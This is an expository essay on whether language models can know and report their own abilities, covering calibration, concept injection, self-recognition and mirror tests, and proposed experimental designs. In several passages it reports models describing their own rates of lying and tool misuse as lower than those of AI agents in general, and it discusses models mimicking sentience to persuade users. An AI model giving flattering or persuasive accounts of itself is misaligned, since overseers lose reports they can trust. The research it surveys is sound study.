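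Even recent models are poor at predicting their own strengths. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models and model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model saw the exact questions from an ability test and predicted how well it would do in each subject. The models' predictions correlated with their results at 0.43, whereas the average result of the other models correlated at 0.83. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so each had few distinctive strengths to predict, but they did not predict even the shared pattern well.

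### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Models may monitor their knowledge poorly because developers seldom reward them for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models, like students taking exams, guess when unsure because guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. *Nature* published the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

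Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. If a wrong answer also earns zero, the expected score from answering is p. That is never less than zero, so guessing always pays, however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

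which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | −1.60 | "I don't know" |
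| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 35 percent chance on the rest. Without a penalty, it averages 0.65 points by always answering and only 0.475 by answering just the questions it is sure of, so acting on its uncertainty lowers its score. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it averages −0.40 by always answering, zero by never answering, and 0.40 by answering only when sure. The penalty makes monitoring worthwhile, as a large reward for a difficult task did in Watson's simulation. Yet nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know."

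Even the right penalty might not produce a self-model. A model could earn most of the available points by learning which topics are hard for everyone, as an animal can learn which stimuli bring few rewards. It needs information about itself only where its knowledge gaps differ from those of other models.

### Predicting and describing their own behavior

A model that predicts its own behavior shows self-knowledge only if it does better than an outsider with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a reply would begin with a vowel. A second model was then trained on records of the first one's behavior. The first model still predicted itself more accurately than the second model did, so it apparently had information that its behavior did not reveal.

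One possible mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model works out the reply it would give and identifies the relevant feature of that reply. This wouldn't require a stored description of its behavior. Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. For several features of longer replies, models did no better than guessing the most common behavior, presumably because they can't work out a long reply in one pass through the network. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them.

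Later experiments give mixed results on how far the advantage extends. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behavior without special training, though success varies by model and task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible in some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

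Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models can introspect about their knowledge of language. A model that has learned English gives "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here." Experimenters can compare those probabilities with the model's answers when they ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. The answers and probabilities will tend to agree in any competent model, because all such models learn similar grammar. Song and Mahowald therefore asked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of another model with almost the same knowledge. They found no evidence of this across 21 open models, on either grammar or word prediction.

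The conditions were favorable to introspection, since a model computes these probabilities whenever it writes and the experimenters hadn't altered its activations. The models evidently answered without introspecting, as a native speaker might recite a grammar rule learned in school. The result doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict their own behavior. But it means that agreement between a model's statements and its behavior is weak evidence of self-knowledge unless experimenters also test a similar model for comparison.

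Blandfort and Pawar studied behavior that matters for safety, such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. They asked each model how often it would do these things in various situations, then measured how often it did.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
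| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general," same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

A model's account of itself was therefore mostly an account of AI assistants. The models did have individual habits to report, since most of the measurable variation on tests that required following a company's policies while using tools was specific to each model. The only reliable effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions but also changed the behavior, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

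Models do better with habits that experimenters have just trained into them. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned toward a behavior, such as making risky choices, can describe this tendency when asked. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts this among several cases in which models describe a policy they learned only implicitly. A model could do so without observing itself if the training strengthened the idea of risk throughout the network, affecting both its choices and its descriptions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite later work that supports a similar explanation by tracing the ability to a single direction in the model's activations. That direction isn't a self-model if it also makes the model describe strangers as reckless.

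Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice using randomly generated weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes how the models then reported those weights accurately. The models could not have learned the random weights from human writing, so imitation can't explain this result. They may still have been reporting information stored during training, without monitoring their decisions as they made them.

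### Injected concepts

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter can change the state and leave the text alone. Lindsey did this in Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

1. He recorded the model's activations as it read "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference served as a representation of that word's concept.
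2. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, he added the representation to the activations in one layer while the model read the question and answered.
4. The question was whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word for it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its success.

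Given these rates, a correct report is informative, but a denial is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of the trials contain an injection and the model denies every one that it fails to identify, a denial lowers the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 percent (0.8/1.8). In some failures, the injected concept appeared in the denial itself. After an injection of "ocean," for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections overwhelmed the model, which then talked about the concept or produced gibberish.

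In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually said it had not. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it tended to say the word was intentional. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word, not just to answer questions about injection.

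Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied smaller open models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, because developers often train models to deny having thoughts.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
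|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 54% | Up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32% | Up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | About 40% | – | 42% |

The Qwen and Llama rates exclude incoherent answers, and the researchers injected concepts at different places and strengths across models, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that models can report an injection much more often than they correctly name the injected concept.

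The prompt also strongly affects whether a model reports an injection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied injections. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. Even before it read the document, its middle layers showed signs of detection, which the last layers weakened.

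### What the models detect

In most cases, the models seem to detect that something is wrong without identifying what. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75 percent of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple." If the models had partly perceived the injected concept, their mistakes should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detecting an injection gives a model no information about the injected concept, and that models name the right concept only because the injection makes them likely to talk about it.

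Their controls also weaken the evidence for some of the detections. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to answer that another model had received one as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where Qwen was clearly more likely to report an injection in itself, it answered 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) avoided yes-or-no questions by asking models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Models could identify it only when the injection was in an early layer.

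Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials in which someone altered the model's activations were also the only trials in which something was unusual. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they failed to tell prompt manipulation from injection.

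Zou, Sun and colleagues reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) that detecting an anomaly is introspective if the anomaly is internal and causes the report. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions, and asked the model to name the position or say "none." Three small models named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but the concepts were chosen because they worked well. They also found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group affected whether the model reported a change. The other, which had only one or two heads, helped determine which position it reported. Redirecting the second group's attention often made the model name a different position.

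The reports therefore have an internal cause, but that cause may be simple. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear decoder to find which of nine sentences had received an injection, using the model's activations just before it answered. They tested OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training. In a version from early in training, the decoder was right 98 percent of the time, although the model itself was still guessing. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, the decoder was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. An injection leaves a trace that later layers can easily pick up, so a model could locate one without being able to inspect anything else about itself.

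An anomaly signal is a borderline case under the three conditions for a self-model. It changes with the model's state, and the model uses it to answer. But if it responds to a strange prompt in the same way as to altered activations, it represents only that something is odd, which isn't clearly a fact about the model. The "bread" experiment is better evidence of a self-model because the content of the earlier activations affected the model's judgment.

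### Which kinds of training could produce self-knowledge

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of text that others wrote. Its predictions don't affect what comes next, so the argument that agents must predict the consequences of their own actions doesn't apply. Pretraining favors calibration, however. If a statement is true 60 percent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2 = 0.78. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.67. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

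Pretraining does not reward a model for producing "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. In human text, that phrase marks the writer's ignorance, and a model may have learned things the writer didn't know or failed to retain things the writer knew. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore produce the phrase where the writer lacked the answer, whether or not the model had it.

Pretraining can still produce some sensitivity to internal changes as a by-product. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added meaningless noise to a model's activations on one of two sentences. All eight models they tested could identify the disturbed sentence, most of them perfectly at some noise levels. The Olmo model did better than chance even before any assistant training. Nobody had rewarded this ability,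 so developers at least did not engineer it.

Training a model into an assistant seems to add the ability to say whether an injection occurred without raising false alarms. Macar and colleagues tested the published stages of an OLMo model and found that this ability appeared with preference training, which raises the probability of a better response relative to a worse one. In smaller experiments, training on such pairs made the model report injections 14 percentage points more often on trials with one than on trials without. Training on only the better responses left false alarms more common than correct detections. Pairs on any single subject helped somewhat, so the ability did not depend on examples about introspection.

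Macar and colleagues also traced the ability to features in the middle of the network that respond to injections and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. They did not find this circuit in models that had only been pretrained. Much of preference training's contribution may therefore be a reliable default answer that an anomaly can override. The training could favor that default without favoring self-monitoring, because there are reasons for an assistant to deny strange claims about itself.

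Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the most plausible source of a useful self-model. An agent that writes software for hours sees the results of its own mistakes and has to decide what to check. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each of seven steps right 99 percent of the time and each of the other three right 70 percent of the time. It has time to check three steps and will fix any error it finds. If it checks three at random, it completes the task about 46 percent of the time, but if it knows which three are doubtful, it succeeds 93 percent of the time. Self-monitoring therefore improves the agent's results even when the task is graded only as pass or fail.

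Under these same conditions, the agent that jumped gaps gained from tracking its reach. But the doubtful steps might be hard for any agent, in which case a model of the task would be enough. No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of long tasks on self-knowledge. The OLMo results include a reinforcement learning stage, but both abilities appeared before it.

### Human text as a rival explanation

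Success in several language models doesn't count as several cases of convergence, because Claude, Qwen, Llama and Gemma all learned from large collections of human writing, have similar architectures, and went through similar assistant training. They are more like sister species than like distantly related animals such as apes and dolphins.

Different language models make similar mistakes about their own activations, most likely because they absorbed similar associations from similar text. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both Qwen and Llama, and it was among the most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Macaques and people could each have learned their shared illusion about contrast from experience, but no useful rule about a model's own activations would lead it to guess "apple." Other models' self-descriptions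 also predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own did, which suggests that the models share an account of AI assistants.

Human text is a more serious problem than ordinary shared ancestry, because it contains the products of self-models. A model that learns to write "I'm not sure, but I think" has learned how a system with metacognition talks. A model may even learn about language models from text, since papers on concept injection can become training data. Still, it can't learn from text alone which trials contain an injection. The document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used made their model more likely to report injections, but the model must have used something in its activations to respond so differently to trials with and without an injection.

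Evidence that a model's self-reports are more than imitation must therefore concern facts about the model that no text contains, such as Plunkett's random weights. The self-reports must also depend on the states they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning does not always ensure this. Models learned to report an internal signal accurately by relying on something correlated with it. When the training included direct changes to the signal, they relied more on the signal itself.

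Even a report that passes both tests could be a by-product or the result of deliberate training. To find out whether training favors a self-model because it is useful, researchers could teach two copies of one model different sets of invented facts, then train both on other questions with a penalty for wrong answers. A copy that tracked its own knowledge would answer questions about the facts it had learned and decline those that only the other copy could answer, while a copy that had only learned how people express doubt would treat both sets alike. Researchers could train a second pair without the penalty for comparison. If the ability appeared only with the penalty, and disabling the internal signal behind it lowered the score, that would be good evidence that optimization had produced a self-model because it improved performance.

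## How to test a trained network for a self-model

Researchers have tried several times to adapt the mirror test to language models. Because these models have no face to mark, most attempts use text the model wrote earlier as its reflection. As with animals, some models pass, and many of the passes have simpler explanations than self-recognition.

### Picking out one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90 percent of the time. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from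 human ones, which requires only recognizing machine-written text. Llama 2 also reversed 89 percent of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, so its answers depended mostly on position. The researchers use "self" only as a label for the model that wrote the text, and don't claim that the models represent themselves.

A strong model can also score well on a self-recognition test just by claiming the best answer as its own. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions" whose answers should reveal which model had answered. All ten answered the questions, the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, and each model then tried to pick out its own answer. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only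 30 percent of the time, worse than guessing. When the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, the pattern was much the same.

Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether they had written each of 1,000 short texts. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so one that always said no would be right 90 percent of the time. The models averaged 82 percent, and 72 percent on longer texts. When they had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they did about as well as chance. On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts. GPT-5 once ruled itself out because it believed that GPT-5 "isn't released yet," so its knowledge of itself evidently came from text written before its release.

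Even a perfect score on a test of whether a model recognizes its own text might show only that the model knows its own style, as a handwriting expert knows other people's. *A Mirror Test for LLMs* describes a game designed to distinguish this from having a self-model. On each turn, the model writes one word. It then sees that word beside a word from another source, with neither labeled, and has up to 20 turns to work out which source it is. One good strategy is to write a word so odd that it can only be a deliberate signal.

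Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect at first, mainly because it recognized words it tended to use, such as "Kaleidoscope." Its accuracy fell to chance when the other source repeated Claude's words for the first few turns and then continued in the same style. GPT-5.4 planned signals to itself and left odd marks, such as "zyzzyva" and "zxqv9," but then failed to recognize them as its own.

### Screenshots and simulated mirrors

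In *ChatGPT can learn indirect control*, a user of the forum LessWrong replied to each of ChatGPT's messages with a screenshot of their conversation. The user challenged it to make the images contain the days of the week, without explaining where the images came from. ChatGPT could win by writing the days in its reply, so that they appeared in the next screenshot, and it succeeded in three of four games. Much of its success seems to have come from reading its name, since the screenshots labeled its messages "ChatGPT." Without the label it often failed, although one reader got it to win. It also mistook screenshots of another conversation for its own.

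In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated body in a room with a mirror. The models could see their body's color only in the mirror and had to walk to the cube of the same color. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 91 percent of the time with the mirror and 52 percent without it. Its correct choices without the mirror must have come from guessing or some unintended cue, so only the improvement is evidence that it used the mirror. When the instructions misstated its body's color, it looked in the mirror in every trial but chose correctly in only 14 percent of them.

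*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Gallup's experiment by having models move a simulated hand to a mark on their body. People always succeeded. The best of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for random movements. These models are no longer the newest. They may also have failed because they steer badly in three dimensions, so, as with dolphins, their failure to touch the mark is weak evidence against self-recognition.

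### What would count as a mark

A mark has to change the system itself in a way the system can discover only by the route the experimenter wants to test. A sham mark repeats the procedure without making the relevant change.

*A Mirror Test for LLMs* argues that a strange sentence inserted into one of a language model's earlier messages is a poor mark, because noticing it requires only familiarity with the model's usual style or training to watch for tampering. Concept injection is a better mark because it leaves the text unchanged. The sham mark would then be a change of the same size in a random direction. But models can often detect random noise too, much as a beluga may feel a sham mark of clear lip gloss. The test should therefore check whether the model responds differently to the real mark and the sham, in a way that fits what the real mark changed.

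### The dispute over introspection

Researchers also disagree about when a model's report about itself counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which the report must accurately describe an internal state that helped cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do, so they concluded that it was imitating human writers.

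They then asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. People have no such setting, so a model can't copy a human report about it. When Gemini correctly inferred a low temperature from the consistency of its own writing, they counted this as minimal introspection, because the temperature had affected the text, which had then affected the answer.

Song and colleagues object that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose a doctor takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows the patient the thermometer afterward. The patient can then report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which the patient lacks.

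The study also found that the temperature reports were unreliable. Four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting, because the reports were based on the style the models had been told to use.

Comșa and Shanahan can reply that, according to some philosophers, even people lack privileged access. On that view, people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, so Song and colleagues' definition could exclude human introspection. But their stricter definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model's reports, since a report that anyone could have produced from the same text adds no information. A self-model doesn't require privileged access, but testing for that access is the best way to rule out that a model's reports come only from general knowledge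 about language models.

Privileged access may not be enough to show a self-model either. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measure of activity passes a threshold. The rule uses information that is not in the text, but it needs no representation of the network's states as its own. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second process that represents the first. The same dispute arose over animal metacognition, where Perner distinguished being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain.

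Experimenters also have to show that the network couldn't have worked out the answer from the input alone. In some experiments, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted these labels at least as well as the models did.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, avoided this problem by keeping the text fixed. A model repeated one sentence 50 times and received a score based on its activations after each repetition. It had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured. In one typical comparison, a measure of positive sentiment rose even when the scores were random. Across four models, any real control was small and inconsistent. This is evidence against control in that setting, but a model might still monitor a state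 it cannot change at will.

### A test in six steps

A stronger test would check the three conditions for a self-model directly:

1. Name what the self-model is supposed to represent, such as the kinds of mistakes the network makes.
2. Change that fact about the network, without describing the change in any text.
3. Check whether the network's judgment about itself changes to match.
4. Compare its judgment with that of an outside predictor that has the same record of its behavior.
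5. Find the internal signal behind the judgment and alter it.
6. Check whether the network then controls its behavior less well, while its other abilities stay the same.

Suppose a coding agent works on 1,000 four-step tasks (all the numbers here are invented). Researchers have chosen tasks on which it makes exactly one mistake, at the same step every time it repeats the task. Before starting each task, the agent must choose one step to be checked, and the check fixes any mistake there. If it guessed, it would complete 25 percent of the tasks. It chooses the right step, and so completes the task, 60 percent of the time.

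The researchers then disable a small part of the network, which moves the mistake to a different step in 400 of the tasks. The agent's checks on those tasks could follow either pattern:

| What guides the agent | Checks the new mistake | Checks the old mistake | Checks another step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current abilities | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| A fixed self-description | 13% | 60% | 27% |

For a sham mark, the researchers disable an equally large part that doesn't affect where the mistakes occur. The agent's checks should then stay where they were. If the agent needs practice before it adjusts to the real change, the outside predictor should see the same practice runs.

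Suppose the outside predictor finds the right step 45 percent of the time, 15 points less often than the agent. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the difference is probably not luck. With 40 tasks, the standard error is about 11 points, and the difference could well be luck. The predictor might also do worse because it is a weaker model or has seen too few examples. A copy of the agent from before the change would be a good choice of predictor, since it has nearly the same knowledge and skills. If the changed agent still predicts its own mistakes better than this copy does, it probably has information that the record lacks. The predictor must not run the changed agent, because it could then find every mistake by watching.

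Suppose the outside predictor also reaches 60 percent. This gives no evidence of privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* found a similar result when two small models predicted each other as accurately as they predicted themselves. The agent could still have a self-model that it learned from the same record, or it may know only which steps are difficult for everyone. To test between these possibilities, researchers can use other agents' mistakes to choose the steps. If that also works 60 percent of the time, the agent may have only a model of the tasks.

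The agent and the predictor can also score equally while using different information. Out of 1,000 tasks, both might be right on the same 400, and each might be right on another 200 that the other gets wrong. A predictor that saw the agent's choices, and knew when to trust them, could then reach 80 percent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly gave predictors an explanation of a model's answer, written either by that model or by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every model family. Some of the models could draw on their earlier written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which had none.

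For the last two steps, the researchers look for a signal, present before the agent starts work, that predicts where it will make its mistake. They then replace this signal with the one from another task. Invented results for a successful test might look like this:

| Change to the network | Check reserved for the right step | Steps correct before the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% |
| Signal replaced | 27% | 75% |
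| Random change of the same size | 59% | 75% |

If the agent also got more steps wrong, the researchers might simply have damaged its general ability.

Li and colleagues did something close to these last steps. They changed the few directions in a model's activations that mark a message as its own. In all seven configurations they tested, the model then said it had written its own message at most 7 percent of the time. Changing random directions had much less effect, and the models still answered at least 93 percent of unrelated questions correctly. The change also affected the models' behavior in a guessing game where nobody asked who had written what. But these directions represent a label that the conversation format attaches to a message, whoever wrote it, so the result is evidence that models represent their role in a conversation, not their abilities or habits. Ackerman's team similarly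 found a direction that made a Llama 3 model claim or deny having written arbitrary texts (*From Implicit to Explicit*, 2025).

Researchers can also check whether a network's reports and its decisions depend on the same parts of the network. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a model learned to make choices for fictional characters according to random preferences. Partway through training, its choices matched those preferences well, but its descriptions of the preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. The correlation later reached 0.83, although the model was never trained to describe the preferences. The parts that mattered for choosing and for describing overlapped more in models that gave accurate descriptions (0.34) than in models that did not (0.08). But because the preferences belonged to characters such as Gregor Samsa, the model may have been describing a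 character rather than itself.

### Controls from animal research

Most of the ways such a test could go wrong have already misled researchers who study animals.

| Problem in animal tests | Equivalent in a network | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees touch their faces anyway | A model claims most texts as its own | Count its claims about other models' texts |
| A bird may feel the sticker | A name label or a trace of the change gives the answer away | Remove labels and use a sham change |
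| Trained pigeons peck at a hidden dot | Developers have trained the model on the test | See whether the ability carries over to a new task |
| A monkey learns which stimuli bring few rewards | A model learns which tasks are hard for everyone | Compare it with an outside predictor and with other models' mistakes |
| A monkey may notice its own hesitation | A model reads the doubts in its own written reasoning | Make it choose before it starts |
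| Wrasse ignore blue marks | A model has no reason to use what it knows | Make its score depend on the judgment |
| Crows pass in one laboratory and fail in another | One team gets a result with one model and prompt | Have other teams repeat it with other models |

The wrasse's problem is easy to overlook in language models, because training can make them reluctant to claim things about themselves. In Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no test, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer no because it shouldn't claim a text without being certain, so its answers partly reflected caution. But caution can't explain why the models also did no better than guessing when they had to choose from a list.

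### The gaming problem

Training on human text creates a problem for testing networks that animal researchers don't have. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain in YFile (2023) that a system without feelings can use this text to mimic the behavior that persuades people it has them, even without intending to deceive. They call this the gaming problem. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* describes dozens of ChatGPT users who wrote to a researcher in early 2025 because the chatbot had told them it was "waking up." Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* says a system might show every marker of sentience only because it had learned how to persuade us.

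Andrews and Birch write about sentience, but the same problem affects tests for self-models. A model has probably read about the mirror test, for example. The problem is easier to solve for self-models, though, because researchers can check a model's judgments against facts, such as where the coding agent makes its mistakes, while there is no agreed way to check whether a system feels anything. The agent might describe its weaknesses convincingly by imitating text, but imitation would not lead it to move its checks to the right steps after a change that no text describes.

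In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested keeping an AI system from learning about consciousness and then testing whether it came up with the idea on its own. Doing the same for self-models would be harder. Developers could remove papers on introspection in language models from the training data, but novels, diaries and emails are full of people saying what they remember, doubt and intend. Removing those too would leave the model much less language to learn from. The model might also have a self-model but lack the words to describe it, so a test should rely on its choices, such as which tasks it reserves a check for.

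A more practical experiment would train two copies of a model, one with text about language models' abilities and one without. If only the first could predict its own mistakes, its knowledge probably came from that text. Researchers could also train the coding agent on documents saying that models like it usually fail at the last step, when it actually fails at the second. An agent that tracked its own mistakes would use its check on the second step. An agent that relied on the documents would save its check for the last step, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually trusted the false color over the mirror.
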